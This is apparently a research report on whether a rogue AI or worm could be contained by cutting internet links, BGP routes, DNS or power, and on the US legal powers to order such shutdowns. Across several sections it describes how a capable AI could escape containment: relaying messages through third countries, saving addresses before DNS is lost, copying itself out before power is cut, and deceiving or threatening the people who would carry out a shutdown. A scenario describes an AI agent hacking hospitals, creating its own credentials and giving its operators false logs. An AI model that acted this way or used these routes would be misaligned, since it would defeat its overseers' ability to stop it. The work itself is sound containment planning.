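In September 2026, the research firm TeleGeography's interactive map showed 607 cable systems in service and 102 planned, according to Burdette. The firm deliberately leaves out research networks and cables for private government use. Its printed *Submarine Cable Map 2026* (2026) shows 694 systems and 1,893 landings, including those under construction. A competing list has more than 750 entries and, according to Sherrington and Langham's *Submarine cable database 1H 2026* (2026), covers all publicly announced cables.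 None of these totals includes secret cables.

Counts of exchange points vary more. In 2026, the *Advanced Search* page of PeeringDB, a directory that network operators maintain, listed 1,310 exchange points and 5,865 data centres and similar facilities where networks can connect. Packet Clearing House, a non-profit organisation that supports exchange points, published a country-by-country list in March 2026 totalling only 857. Its full directory is larger, perhaps because it includes exchange points that have closed or are only planned. Vegoda's *Counting IXPs and IXP Databases* compared that directory with two others and found totals of 1,092, 1,192 and 1,226. An exchange point in one directory may be missing from another.

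Only about 44 percent of the networks in the global routing system (almost 35,000 of 78,837) list themselves in PeeringDB, according to *PeeringDB Shows that Automation Drives Network Interconnection Growth* (Vegoda, 2026). Those that do may leave out some of their connections. The Swedish exchange operator Netnod told Luciani and Souter that its members sometimes forget to register all of theirs, or don't bother.

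### How small gaps compound

Suppose 40 links cross the border of a region, and each has a 98 percent chance of being on the responder's list. If these chances are independent, the probability that the list is complete is

$$0.98^{40} \approx 0.45$$

The responder is therefore more likely than not to miss at least one link. To have a 90 percent chance of listing every link, the responder would need a 99.7 percent chance of finding each one.

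Real omissions are unlikely to be independent, because whatever hides one link, such as military secrecy, may hide several. If the average were still 98 percent, the chance of a complete list would be higher than 0.45, but an incomplete list would tend to be missing several links.

Comparing two independently made lists of links gives a rough estimate of how many links are missing from both. Biologists estimate fish populations in a similar way. Suppose one team finds 30 links and another finds 28, with 24 on both lists. The first team found 24 of the second team's 28 links, or six-sevenths. If it also found about six-sevenths of all the links, there are about 35 in total. The two lists together contain 34, so about one link is probably missing. The estimate will be too low if some links are hidden from both teams for the same reason.

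### The dispute over hubs

Researchers have disagreed since 2000 about whether the internet has critical hubs. If it does, a responder might be able to disable a few of them instead of finding every link.

That year, Albert, Jeong and Barabási studied "scale-free" networks in *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*. In these networks, most points have few connections and a small number have very many. The share of points with $k$ connections falls roughly as $k^{-\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is a constant. One of their examples was a map of 6,209 autonomous systems. Removing 2.5 percent of them at random did not change the average length of the shortest paths between the others, but removing the most connected 2.5 percent more than tripled it. The network broke into pieces when about the most connected 3 percent were removed, fewer than 200 autonomous systems.

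Cohen, Erez and colleagues, in *Resilience of the Internet to random breakdowns*, derived a formula for random failures. A randomly connected network holds together as long as someone who follows a link to a new point can usually find another link leading onward. If $p_c$ is the share of points that must fail before the network falls apart, then

$$1 - p_c = \frac{1}{\kappa - 1}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{\langle k^2 \rangle}{\langle k \rangle}$$

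The angle brackets mean an average over all points before any fail. Squaring gives great weight to the few points with very many connections, so $\kappa$ is large in a scale-free network. For an internet of a million points with $\alpha$ at about 2.5, $\kappa$ is roughly 100, so about 99 percent of the points would have to fail.

Deliberate removal is much more damaging. Cohen and colleagues calculated in *Breakdown of the Internet under intentional attack* that removing a share $p$ of the points, starting with the most connected, disables a share $p^{(\alpha-2)/(\alpha-1)}$ of the remaining points' links. When $\alpha$ is 2.5, the exponent is one third, so removing the top 1 percent of points disables about 22 percent of those links.

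These calculations assume that some nodes have many more connections than others, but that the network is otherwise wired at random. Doyle, Alderson and colleagues (2005) replied in *The “robust yet fragile” nature of the Internet* that engineers don't build router networks that way. A router can handle only so much data, so it can have many slow connections or a few fast ones. Long cables are expensive, so operators combine traffic near its source and send it over a small number of fast links. The routers with the most connections are therefore at the edge of the network, and losing one affects only the customers it serves.

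Doyle and colleagues tested this with small artificial networks whose routers had the same numbers of connections but were arranged differently. One had its most connected routers in the centre. Another resembled Abilene, a real network linking American universities, and could carry more than 100 times as much data. They removed routers one by one, starting with those whose loss did the most damage, until about a fifth were gone, and rerouted the traffic. The network with central hubs was fragile, as Albert and colleagues would have predicted. The Abilene-like network still carried more data after substantial damage than the hub network did when intact.

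Alderson, Doyle and Willinger (2019), in *Lessons from “A first-principles approach to understanding the Internet’s router-level topology”*, later identified the error in the original argument. If new points tend to connect to points that already have many connections, the network becomes very uneven, with critical hubs in the middle. But networks can become uneven in other ways, so unevenness doesn't show that such hubs exist.

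Doyle and colleagues make the more convincing argument about routers, because their account fits both the limits of the equipment and the published plans of a real network. But they did not test the map of autonomous systems, so their work does not rebut the 3 percent result.

The main problem with using that result is that a large autonomous system would be hard to remove. A large carrier is one point on the map but may have thousands of routers in dozens of countries, and a responder would have to disable them all or persuade the carrier to do so. Maps based on routing announcements also miss many direct connections between networks, so they make the internet look easier to break up than it is. The figure is also old, and the internet now has more than 12 times as many autonomous systems as that map did.

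### Where links come together

Recent measurements do find concentration, but in buildings and on stretches of coast. Sahoo and Acharya looked at where 47 large network operators, which form 1,081 possible pairs, have equipment. In 153 of those pairs, both operators had equipment on the same campus in Marseille, as would happen if 18 of the 47 were there. Sites in Frankfurt, Hong Kong and Singapore had 136 pairs each, equivalent to 17 operators.

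They also studied 68 undersea cable systems in 12 intercontinental corridors, checking whether each pair of systems in the same corridor had landing points inside a shared coastal zone with a 25-kilometre radius. Across the Atlantic, 31 percent of pairs did, compared with 81 percent in the Red Sea and 100 percent in two Asian corridors. Eleven systems land in one such zone at Tuas in Singapore, and another 11 in one at Chikura in Japan.

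To check whether these zones reflect a real shared risk, Sahoo and Acharya compared them with records of damage in 2024. Of 11 pairs of cables damaged in the same event, 10 shared a zone, compared with about 10 percent of pairs from different corridors. They also searched routing data for networks that lost routes in the same minute after a cable was damaged. They found none among the 12 pairs they expected to be affected, while shuffled data produced coincidences 44 percent of the time. A responder therefore can't count on routing records to reveal which connections share a cable.

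The concentration makes some cuts easier, but by less than one might expect from the numbers. Even where 11 cables lie within 25 kilometres of each other, someone would still have to cut all 11. An operator with equipment in Marseille may also send the relevant traffic through another city. The public maps show stylised routes, so a ship's crew could not use them to find a cable on the seabed. The Atlantic, which separates the copies in Frankfurt and Virginia, is the least concentrated of the 12 corridors.

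Disabling a large exchange point would leave the private connections between its participating networks working. This applies even to exchanges that can look like hubs, such as DE-CIX in Frankfurt, which has 1,017 participating networks, according to the Internet Society.

Some countries have obvious chokepoints. TeleGeography lists about two dozen active or planned cables in Egypt, many of them on the route between Europe and Asia. Packet Clearing House counts 78 countries and territories with only one internet exchange point and 48 with none. Disabling a country's only exchange point might not cut the country off, because its international cables may not pass through it. But Packet Clearing House considers domestic exchange points essential for keeping a country connected internally when its international cables are damaged. In a country without one, local traffic may travel abroad and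 back, so cutting the international links could disconnect networks inside the country from each other as well as from the rest of the world.

### Breaking up the network or isolating a region

Breaking a network into pieces is a different task from isolating a chosen region. Albert and colleagues measured the size of the largest connected piece, which indicates little about whether two particular points are still connected. When one of their simulated networks of 10,000 points broke up, some fragments had as many as 100 points, and two copies of a program in the same fragment could still communicate. Conversely, a responder could isolate an island that has only two cables by cutting both, and the rest of the internet would stay in one piece.

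Breaking up the whole network might make sense against a worm whose copies could be anywhere. Vermeer doubts that even a global shutdown would be fully effective, because the internet has so many alternative routes and spans so many countries.

If the responder knows where the process is running, it is usually better to isolate that region. Smaller regions have fewer links to find. A continent may have hundreds of cables crossing its coasts and land borders, while a data centre may have only a handful. Someone can also walk around a data centre, trace each cable to the wall and check the roof for a satellite terminal.

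## Ways to cut the links, and who can order it

Nearly all the links on a responder's list belong to companies that have paying customers on those links and no standing duty to turn them off. A responder can unplug cables, have networks stop announcing their routes, take down the directory of names, or switch off the power. These methods differ in how fast they work, what they leave running, and how many owners have to cooperate.

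Vermeer's RAND paper of November 2025 examines several ways of cutting network links that the United States might try to use to shut down the global internet, acting alone and at short notice. The same methods can also isolate one country or one building, which requires persuading far fewer people.

### Withdrawing routes

Routers learn how to reach other networks through BGP announcements, so an operator can disconnect its network by withdrawing its announcements, without anyone visiting a site. Neighbouring networks delete the route to the network's addresses and pass the withdrawal on, and within minutes most routers elsewhere have nowhere to send packets for those addresses. An operator can also leave the announcements in place and set its routers to discard the traffic, as Iranian networks did in 2026.

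Withdrawing a route leaves all the equipment working, so machines inside the network can still reach each other, and a private line that doesn't rely on BGP still carries data. It also blocks incoming packets more than outgoing ones, because many routers send any packet without a specific route to a default neighbour. A program inside may therefore still be able to send data out, even though no reply can come back.

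On 4 October 2021, a faulty maintenance command accidentally disconnected Facebook's data centres from each other, and its DNS servers, as programmed, withdrew their own routes. Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp were unreachable for about six hours. The data centres had power throughout, but engineers couldn't log in remotely and had to go there in person. A responder who withdraws a network's routes may be locked out in the same way.

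To shut down the whole internet this way, Vermeer would start with the Tier 1 providers. These are the backbone carriers that can reach every other network without paying for the connection. If all of them withdrew all their routes at once, he argues, nearly the entire internet would become unreachable. He lists three assumptions behind the plan:

1. The US government could take control of all, or nearly all, Tier 1 providers around the world simultaneously.
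2. Stopping those providers would be enough to stop internet traffic, and the AI could not build fast replacement routes through smaller and private networks.
3. The providers could stop routing quickly once the government controlled them.

The first assumption is doubtful because most Tier 1 providers are probably outside the United States, and nobody publishes a definitive list of them. Controlling only the American ones might do no more than isolate the United States from the rest of the world. Other networks would also notice such a large anomaly, and their monitoring systems might automatically filter or reverse it. Vermeer considers BGPSec, a security extension to BGP that depends on a few central authorities, as a shortcut, but too few networks use it for the effect to be global.

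He considers the second assumption the least realistic, since a very capable AI might configure new routes through systems it already controlled. The same plan would work much better against an ordinary worm, which can't negotiate new routes.

### Disabling DNS

The root servers are at the top of the DNS directory and direct queries to the servers for endings such as .com and .de. Twelve organisations run the 13 root servers, which have copies at nearly 2,000 locations. If all the copies went down, other DNS servers' stored records of where to send queries would gradually expire, and names would stop working.

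Vermeer judges this "the more tractable option", mainly because so few organisations would have to cooperate. Nine of the 12 have their headquarters in the United States, and three of those are parts of the US government. The others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, all of them friendly countries. The plan still needs three assumptions:

1. The United States could take control of all 12 operators and shut down all 13 root servers at once.
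2. The AI depends on names to spread, and could not simply use numerical addresses.
3. The copies of root data stored elsewhere would not be enough to keep names working.

Domain names would keep working for a while because DNS servers store recent answers. Vermeer estimates that most lookups would fail only after about a day. Some administrators keep a copy of the whole root file, which is public and only about two megabytes, and could keep looking up names for longer.

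The second assumption is weaker, because a clever AI could save the addresses it needs in advance. Vermeer observes that DNS exists to help people, who are bad at remembering numbers. Two days into a root server shutdown, a hospital might be unable to find its suppliers online, while the AI's copies in Frankfurt and Virginia could still exchange results because they had saved each other's addresses. The method is tractable only in that few people have to agree to it.

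Disabling name lookups would still stop some programs, because rented cloud machines often change their addresses and an agent that uses a company's model usually finds it by name. A much narrower version removes only the names that a particular program uses. This requires the cooperation of the companies that manage those names and leaves everyone else's connections alone, but the program can get around it if it has other names or addresses.

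### Disconnecting cables and exchange points

Unplugging a cable immediately stops all traffic on it, including packets sent by numerical address, and software cannot reconnect it. Getting technicians to every site and persuading the owners to let them in is slow. Both halves of the divided network keep working internally.

Vermeer calls this approach more robust than the other two, but says it would be physically impossible to disconnect the entire internet on any useful timescale. Nearly every country would have to agree, and then thousands of people would have to pull cables at hundreds of sites. A large exchange point has many redundant connections and may have no central place to disable. Explosives or power cuts would be quicker, but there are too many exchange points for one country to destroy them all. Even if responders disabled every exchange point, undersea cable and satellite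 operator, the private connections between networks would remain. He concludes that disconnecting the internet promptly would require significantly rebuilding its infrastructure in advance.

He is more hopeful about a partial version. He thinks disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some key groups of undersea cables would probably disrupt a significant majority of internet traffic. He bases this partly on a 2016 estimate that 50 to 70 percent of all traffic passed through the data centres of Loudoun County, Virginia. That estimate is old and covers whole data centres, not just the exchange points inside them.

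Still, losing most of the capacity would slow some kinds of spread. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. Copying it takes about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second and about 22 hours at 100 megabits per second, which would give responders much more time to act. The same reduction would make no practical difference to a worm small enough to send in a second.

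### What a global shutdown would achieve

Vermeer concludes that even if all the assumptions held, each of these methods would only hinder or contain the rogue AI. People would still have to eradicate it by other means, and organise that work without the internet.

To eradicate the rogue AI, he discusses two kinds of specialised AI tool. One would copy itself widely and use up the computing resources that the rogue AI needs. The other would search infected machines for the rogue AI and delete it. He considers these tools more promising than the other options but highly speculative, and they might themselves get out of control. They would also need the internet to spread, so in his example of a layered strategy, responders release them before shutting it down.

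The paper concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to be reliable against an AI that has already spread worldwide, that governments should plan and coordinate before a crisis, and that the lack of good options makes prevention especially important.

This pessimism applies only to the actions Vermeer considered, those that the United States could take alone, quickly and with global reach against an AI dangerous enough to justify enormous damage. He left out local measures such as dividing a network or cutting power to a data centre, and said they would probably be critical parts of an overall strategy. His paper therefore gives little reason to doubt that a responder could isolate a program in one known building.

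### Switching off the power

The data centre's operator is best placed to halt a process by cutting its power, because the operator can shut off both the grid supply and the building's own backup, stopping every machine within minutes. A utility company can shut off only the grid supply.

Data centres can run without the grid because customers pay for uninterrupted service. Batteries take over immediately and last until diesel generators start, and sites commonly store enough fuel for a day or more. In July 2024, a power line fault in northern Virginia led about 60 data centres to switch to backup power almost simultaneously. Some new AI data centres also have their own gas turbines. If a utility disconnects a data centre, it may therefore keep running until its fuel runs out, and someone has to stop further deliveries. Exchange points and cable landing stations have backup power too, so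 turning off the grid is also a slow way to cut links.

Vermeer considers a far more destructive option, a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse. A nuclear weapon exploded in space releases a burst of energy that can damage electronics on the ground. He writes that this would make sense only if the pulse damaged enough of the right equipment, there were enough weapons and ways to deliver them, the attack hurt the AI more than it hurt humanity, and other nuclear powers did not retaliate. He estimates that covering the contiguous United States with a strong pulse would take 50 to 100 detonations. Even then, ordinary buildings might shield much of the equipment. He finds it extremely unlikely that all four conditions would hold, and notes that cutting power to known targets would do less harm.

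### The escalation ladder

In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a 2026 paper from Brown University, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues examine whether American authorities could get the power cut. They place cutting the power last among six escalating responses because it is the costliest and least precise.

| Rung | Action | Who acts | How it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detection and monitoring | Developer or deployer | The AI conceals its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
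| 2 | Voluntary network disconnection, or cancelling credentials | Developer or cloud provider | The AI has accounts or credentials that no human knows about |
| 3 | Shutting down the model | Developer | Copies are already running on machines outside the developer's control |
| 4 | Shutting down the facility | Data centre operator | The operator refuses, doesn't answer or is compromised, and a court order takes time |
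| 5 | Compelled network disconnection | Carriers, exchange points and the owner of the building | The order has to reach many private parties, one missed path is a problem, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
| 6 | Disconnection from the electrical grid | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the AI uses machines outside the United States |

The paper's main scenario is a moderately dangerous system running on identifiable machines. (In a civilisational emergency, officials might ignore the legal obstacles.) A medium-sized firm licenses a powerful model, adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs it in a colocation data centre, which rents space to many customers. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and starts extracting payments. It creates new credentials for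 itself and gives the firm false logs. The model's developer can't shut the agent down because the licence gave the developer no control over it or the machines it runs on.

If the data centre's operator won't act either, the responder reaches rung five. The action may be physically the same as on rung two, but now the people who control the links have to be forced to take it. Who they are depends on the boundary. They might be the owner and a handful of carriers for a single building, but for a whole region they could include hundreds of companies, some of which the responder has never heard of. The responder also needs a law that allows the order, however small the boundary is.

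Colgan and colleagues describe the available powers as "ill-suited, untested, or both". Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934, for example, lets the president close facilities for wire communication after proclaiming a state of war or threat of war. No president has used it to disconnect part of the internet, and it is quite unclear whether a hacking agent in a rented server room would qualify as a threat of war.

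Rung six has legal problems too. According to Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026), power grid rules weren't written for an urgent need to disconnect an industrial site because of what its computers are doing to people thousands of miles away. Colgan and colleagues think a court order is the realistic route if private firms won't act voluntarily. They call disconnection from the grid a weak backstop at best, partly because backup power kept data centres running when they lost their grid connection in two recent events.

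The lower rungs may not fail independently. A capable AI could deceive or threaten the people responsible for a shutdown, or take over the systems that would carry it out. Multiplying the small chances of failure at each rung would then understate the chance that nobody stops the AI.

All of this assumes that the AI can't quickly move elsewhere. According to the paper, pulling the plug is unlikely to work if an agent can set itself up on other machines faster than anyone can detect it and issue an order. This is a reason to depart from the ladder's sequence and cut the network first, if the responder can, so that the agent can't copy itself out of the building before the power goes off.

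### What US law would allow

Several American politicians proposed new shutdown powers in 2026. Their proposals mostly concern the third rung, where a company shuts down its own model.

Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House of Representatives on 23 July. The bill would require large AI developers to maintain the ability to slow, restrict or shut down their systems. The Department of Homeland Security could order a developer to use that ability after incidents such as an AI sabotaging a shutdown instruction, or unintended AI behaviour causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. The order would have to be proportionate to the danger. The company would carry it out itself, and the department would get no direct access to the company's servers, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*. Fines could reach $2 million a day,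 or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

This could work well against agents that depend on a model hosted by its developer, but it would probably fail in the Brown scenario. The bill covers companies that operate a system costing more than $100 million in computing power to develop and earn at least $500 million a year from it. The medium-sized firm running the agent would probably earn too little to be covered, and the developer might be covered but couldn't carry out the order.

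In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, says the government is "very unlikely" to be able to use such a law immediately against a cyber intrusion. He also worries that companies would treat the legal requirements as a safety target and do no more.

On 16 September, Senator John Kennedy tried to fast-track a separate bill, the AI Emergency Button Act. It would require a kill switch in any advanced AI model sold in the United States but let the companies decide whether to use it. Fast-tracking needed every senator's consent, and Rand Paul objected. He argued that so broad a requirement could extend to search engines and software that checks prescriptions, according to *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (News, 2026). The Senate could still take up the bill in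 the normal way.

A third bill, the Frontier Act, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". Both this bill and the AI Kill Switch Act were under consideration in mid-September, when the House was about to leave until after the midterm elections, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). In late October, Colgan and colleagues found that federal and state officials still had no lawful way to cut an AI's power quickly. They criticised current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to do it.

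California has moved faster. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order that asked officials and outside experts to study a kill switch, among other measures. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* noted that the order did not require companies to build one. Newsom had vetoed a bill with that requirement in 2024.

The resulting report, published on 16 November, recommends letting state officials order an immediate halt to a model when there is compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control. The order would take effect before any court reviewed it, though the developer could ask a judge to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* points out that these recommendations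 aren't binding and that the state currently has no such power.

Newsom's administration has since drafted legislation. According to Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*, Newsom said on 23 November that he wanted lawmakers to pass it within 30 days, before he leaves office. Lawmakers return to Sacramento on 7 December. The proposed power would apply when a developer "cannot or will not" contain its system. An order to the developer might be enough if it is only unwilling, but if it can't contain the system, the order also has to bind whoever runs the machines or the links.

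Neither federal nor Californian law could compel a data centre in Frankfurt to act. To stop the copy there, American officials would need help from German authorities or a company that controls the site.

### Egypt and Iran

Governments have repeatedly disconnected whole countries, which provides some evidence of how well these methods work in practice.

During the protests against President Hosni Mubarak in January 2011, the Egyptian government ordered internet providers to disconnect. Vodafone said that Egyptian law obliged it to comply. Late on 27 January, the main providers withdrew their routes within about half an hour. The monitoring service BGPmon counted 2,903 Egyptian networks before the shutdown and 327 (11 percent) afterwards. One provider, Noor, whose customers included the stock exchange, stayed connected until 31 January. Service returned on 2 February, after about five and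 a half days.

The undersea cables through Egypt kept carrying traffic between Europe and Asia because the providers had withdrawn only Egypt's own routes. Inside the country, most servers and fibre lines stayed on but carried little traffic. The New York Times later reported that many Egyptian services depended on mail and DNS servers abroad. Telephone lines still worked, so some people dialled foreign internet providers with old modems.

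Iran's shutdown of November 2019, which followed protests over fuel prices, took longer to impose. Operators went offline one after another over about a day. Some withdrew their routes, while others blocked the traffic and left their routes in place. NetBlocks, which monitors internet access, measured connectivity at about 5 percent of normal. Access began to return after five days, and much of the country was back online within about a week.

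Domestic services did much better than in Egypt. Iran had spent years building the National Information Network, a system of domestic data centres and connections that can run without the outside world. Banks, government websites and Iranian apps largely kept working.

Iran disconnected again on 8 January 2026, during another wave of protests, and most people had no international access for about three weeks. The authorities also disrupted domestic services and telephone calls at first, then restored banking and other approved services but kept foreign ones blocked. A second shutdown began on 28 February and lasted for weeks, with connectivity at about 4 percent. This figure can't be compared with Egypt's 11 percent, which counted announced networks, because Iran kept announcing its networks over BGP.

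### Why a program is harder to cut off

The governments of Egypt and Iran could give orders to all the network operators whose cooperation they needed. Egypt had a few large providers, and nearly all of Iran's international traffic passes through networks that the state controls. An operator that refused could lose its licence, and its staff could go to prison. Nobody has comparable authority over carriers across two continents or worldwide.

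The governments also needed much less. They wanted to stop crowds from organising and videos from getting out, and a shutdown that leaves 4 percent of connectivity does that quite well. The remaining 4 percent might be enough for a program. Most people also give up after a few failed attempts to connect, and some are afraid of what will happen if the police find a satellite terminal in their home. A program can test every known address around the clock, and the threat of prison has no effect on it.

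The Iranian government achieved something by keeping its domestic network running through the shutdown, but a network like that would make it harder for a responder to stop a distributed program. A program running on a bank's servers in Tehran in November 2019 would have had power, processors and a working national network throughout.

In one respect, though, a government has the harder job, because it has to keep banks, ministries and favoured users connected, and each exception may leave a path open. A responder isolating one rented server room can disconnect everything, because nobody inside needs to stay online.

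## How traffic finds a way around the cut

Routers react to a deliberate cut the same way they react to an anchor damaging a cable, because BGP doesn't report why a link went down. They start looking for another route within seconds. If the responder has missed a link, the routers will probably find it without the program doing anything.

### What routers do when a link fails

Suppose the Frankfurt data centre reaches Virginia through a carrier whose Atlantic cable breaks. The equipment at each end loses the light signal, and the routers there mark the link as down, usually in less than a second. If the carrier has a second cable, it moves the traffic there, and the only effect on other networks may be a slightly longer delay.

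If the carrier has no second cable, it withdraws its route to Virginia, and its neighbours delete that route. The Frankfurt router picks the best route it has through another carrier and announces the change to its own neighbours. Some of the alternatives will be out of date, because they also used the broken cable and the withdrawals haven't reached every router yet. Routers try these routes, receive more withdrawals and move on to the next, a process engineers call path hunting. It ends when every router has either a working route or none.

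Routers commonly wait about 30 seconds between successive updates to a neighbour. The wait prevents a flood of messages but prolongs path hunting, because each round of corrections can take another half minute.

For *Delayed Internet Routing Convergence* (2001), Labovitz, Ahuja and colleagues injected more than 250,000 artificial faults into the internet's routing system over two years. Switching to a backup path took three minutes on average, and routes sometimes fluctuated for as long as 15. During the switch, packet loss was 30 times its normal level and delays were four times as long. Unstable routes now settle faster, in 20 to 50 seconds on average, according to APNIC's *BGP updates in 2025* (2026).

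The withdrawal of a route spreads more slowly than the announcement of a new one. CircleID reports measurements in which a new route reached half of the observed networks within 10 seconds, while a withdrawn one took about two minutes to disappear from 90 percent of them. In *BGP zombies and excessive path hunting*, Herdes, Slater and Zhang describe a slower case at the network company Cloudflare. They withdrew the route to a small block of addresses but kept a route to the larger block containing it. Most major networks took about six minutes to switch to the remaining route, and some packets circled between carriers in the meantime. Cloudflare connects directly to thousands of networks, so the old route could persist in many places. When the team withdrew a route from a less connected network, the problem lasted only about 20 seconds.

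When traffic stops just after a cut, the cause may be path hunting, in which routers search for another route, rather than a partition. If technicians disconnect links one at a time over an afternoon, traffic will move to the remaining links after each step, and the program may have only a few short interruptions before the last link is cut.

### Contracts and spare capacity

A router can use a working cable only if some network offers a route over it, and that is mostly a commercial decision. A company that buys connections from two carriers normally doesn't carry traffic between them, because it would be doing the carriers' work while paying them both. Two regions can therefore be linked by a working physical path that no router uses. But carriers can change their contracts, and they have a strong incentive to do so when their customers are offline.

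Capacity is the other limit on rerouting. BGP does not account for congestion, so a router may move traffic to a link that is already full. Suppose the three routes from the earlier example, with capacities of 100, 100 and 40 gigabits per second, carry 150 between them on a normal day. If one of the larger routes fails, the other two can carry only 140, so routers have to discard some packets.

Congestion disrupts people more than it disrupts a program that can tolerate delay. If a link loses half of its packets at random, a video call would be unusable, but a program that sends each packet ten times has a 99.9 percent chance of getting it through.

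### Recent cable breaks

Two cables in the Baltic Sea failed within a day of each other in November 2024, one between Sweden and Lithuania and the other between Finland and Germany. Aben's *Does the Internet Route Around Damage?* examined the effects using RIPE Atlas, a network of devices that test their connections to each other every four minutes. About 20 percent of the measured paths between Sweden and Lithuania became slower, and the worst-affected tenth gained 10 to 20 milliseconds of delay. About 30 percent of the measured paths between Finland and Germany became slower. Aben found no increase in packet loss from either break, which suggests that the remaining links had enough spare capacity.

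BGP did only part of the rerouting. In *How the Internet Routed Around Cable Damage in the Baltic Sea*, Stergiopoulos (2025) sorted 2,141 paths between Germany and Finland by type of rerouting. Traffic moved to different networks on 637 paths, took another route inside the same networks on 1,044, and passed through the same routers over different circuits on 460. The last two types don't change the list of networks in a BGP announcement, so a responder watching only those lists would have missed most of the rerouting.

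In *A Deep Dive Into the Baltic Sea Cable Cuts*, Cowie, Aben and Davies (2024) attribute the region's resilience to the variety of carriers that networks buy from and to exchange points in many places.

The Red Sea has fewer alternative routes. Three cables there broke on 24 February 2024, disrupting traffic for providers from East Africa to Southeast Asia (Madory, *What Caused the Red Sea Submarine Cable Cuts?*). The monitoring company Kentik (2025) recorded the effects when four failed in September 2025. At 22:32 UTC on 5 September, YemenNet, one of Yemen's two main networks, lost two foreign carriers and fell back on a satellite service. At 22:40, traffic to the Emirati operator du from two of its carriers dropped to zero. Its competitor Etisalat also lost two carriers, and two of its remaining carriers took over more of its routes.

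Delays between Amazon's data centres in Mumbai and Frankfurt stayed high for days, even though one company controlled both ends of the connection. Delays between India and Europe rose by up to 30 percent, according to a Cloudflare figure cited by Gulf News. TRT World's *Red Sea cable cuts paralyse internet access in Asia, Middle East* reports that service deteriorated in India and Pakistan and that customers in the United Arab Emirates complained of slow connections. The word "paralyse" overstates the disruption. Kentik found only a subtle effect on total traffic in the affected countries, because several other large cables on the same route were undamaged.

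In October 2026, a cable between the Philippines and Singapore failed. The Philippine provider Converge moved most of the affected traffic to a pair of fibres it owns in another cable, with little disruption, according to Daily Tribune's *Converge limits impact of Singapore cable outage* (2026). Its competitor Globe, which reported a break at about the same time, had less international bandwidth and slower service. Globe expected repairs to take a few weeks, according to Daily Tribune's *Globe taps backup links after cable break* (2026).

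Poorly connected countries do much worse when cables are damaged. Telecompaper's *Syria blames sabotage for subsea cable disruption* describes how damage to a single cable severely disrupted service across Syria. Stergiopoulos cites Côte d'Ivoire, where an undersea landslide damaged four cables in March 2024.

These accidents all left some links working, whereas a deliberate cut is meant to remove every link at once. They are therefore better evidence of what happens when a responder misses several links. Aben also warns that his measurements can't show how losing another cable would have affected the Baltic.

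If someone cut every Atlantic cable, the detour from Frankfurt to Virginia through Asia and across the Pacific might be 35,000 kilometres long. Light in a fibre covers that distance in about 175 milliseconds, compared with roughly 45 for the present one-way trip. Most of the Atlantic's traffic would compete for the same few routes, so web pages might not load. The extra delay would hardly affect two copies of a program exchanging short lists of results, and they could resend whatever the congested links dropped.

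### Rerouting on purpose

A program, or someone helping it, can also reroute messages deliberately. If the Frankfurt copy can't reach Virginia but both can reach São Paulo, a copy in São Paulo can relay their messages. Each leg is ordinary traffic, so the contracts that limit automatic rerouting don't prevent it. Helpers can also add links that didn't exist when the responder mapped the network, such as a new satellite connection or a disk carried by hand. Some botnets have recovered from disconnection because their operators found another way to reach them.

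The responder has to separate every node on one side from every node on the other, including possible relays in third countries. The responder also has to keep updating the list of links to cut for as long as the cut lasts, because routers find a detour in minutes, but a carrier may need hours or days to arrange one, and a helper might take weeks.

### How much time a leaky cut buys

Suppose the process spreads by copying itself, and the cut blocks most of its attempts to cross into a region that has no copies yet. Let $T$ be the time in which the number of copies doubles, and $f$ the fraction of crossings that still succeed. The cut delays the first arrival by about

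$$T \log_2 \frac{1}{f}$$

If the doubling time $T$ is six hours and the cut blocks 99 percent of crossings, $f$ is 0.01 and the delay is about 40 hours. Each copy is now 100 times less likely to get across, so the source region needs 100 times as many copies to make an arrival as likely as it was before the cut, which takes about 6.6 doublings. A 90 percent cut delays arrival by about 20 hours and a 99.9 percent cut by about 60, so each further tenfold reduction in crossings adds about 20 hours.

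The formula follows from a result by Gautreau, Barrat and Barthélemy (2008), in *Global disease spread*. They considered a disease that starts with one person in a city of $N$ people, $w$ of whom travel to a second city each day. If the number of infections grows at a rate $\lambda$, the disease reaches the second city after an average of

$$\frac{1}{\lambda}\left(\ln\frac{N\lambda}{w} - \gamma\right)$$

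days, where $\gamma$ is a constant of about 0.58. Reducing travel from $w$ to $fw$ adds $\frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{1}{f}$ to this average. That is the same as $T \log_2 \frac{1}{f}$, because the doubling time is $\frac{\ln 2}{\lambda}$.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- The number of copies keeps doubling. If the process has already infected every machine it can reach in the source region, the number of attempts stays constant, and blocking 99 percent of them makes the average wait 100 times as long. The formula then underestimates the benefit.
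- $f$ counts successful crossings. Removing 99 percent of the capacity may leave $f$ close to 1 if the program is small.
- The program doesn't adapt. If its copies can find the surviving link and concentrate on it, $f$ rises during the cut.
- The cut comes early. Suppose the process was already due to make one successful crossing every nine hours or so when the responder acted, and the other region was still clean only by luck. The same model then gives an average gain of about 30 hours instead of 40.
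- The other region really is clean. If it already has a copy, the cut buys no time there at all.

The 40 hours is also a difference between averages. In this example, the arrival time has a standard deviation of about 11 hours, with or without the cut.

The delay a cut produces scales with a worm's doubling time. If the worm doubles every ten seconds, a 99 percent cut made at the very start would delay it by just over a minute.

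### Evidence from travel restrictions

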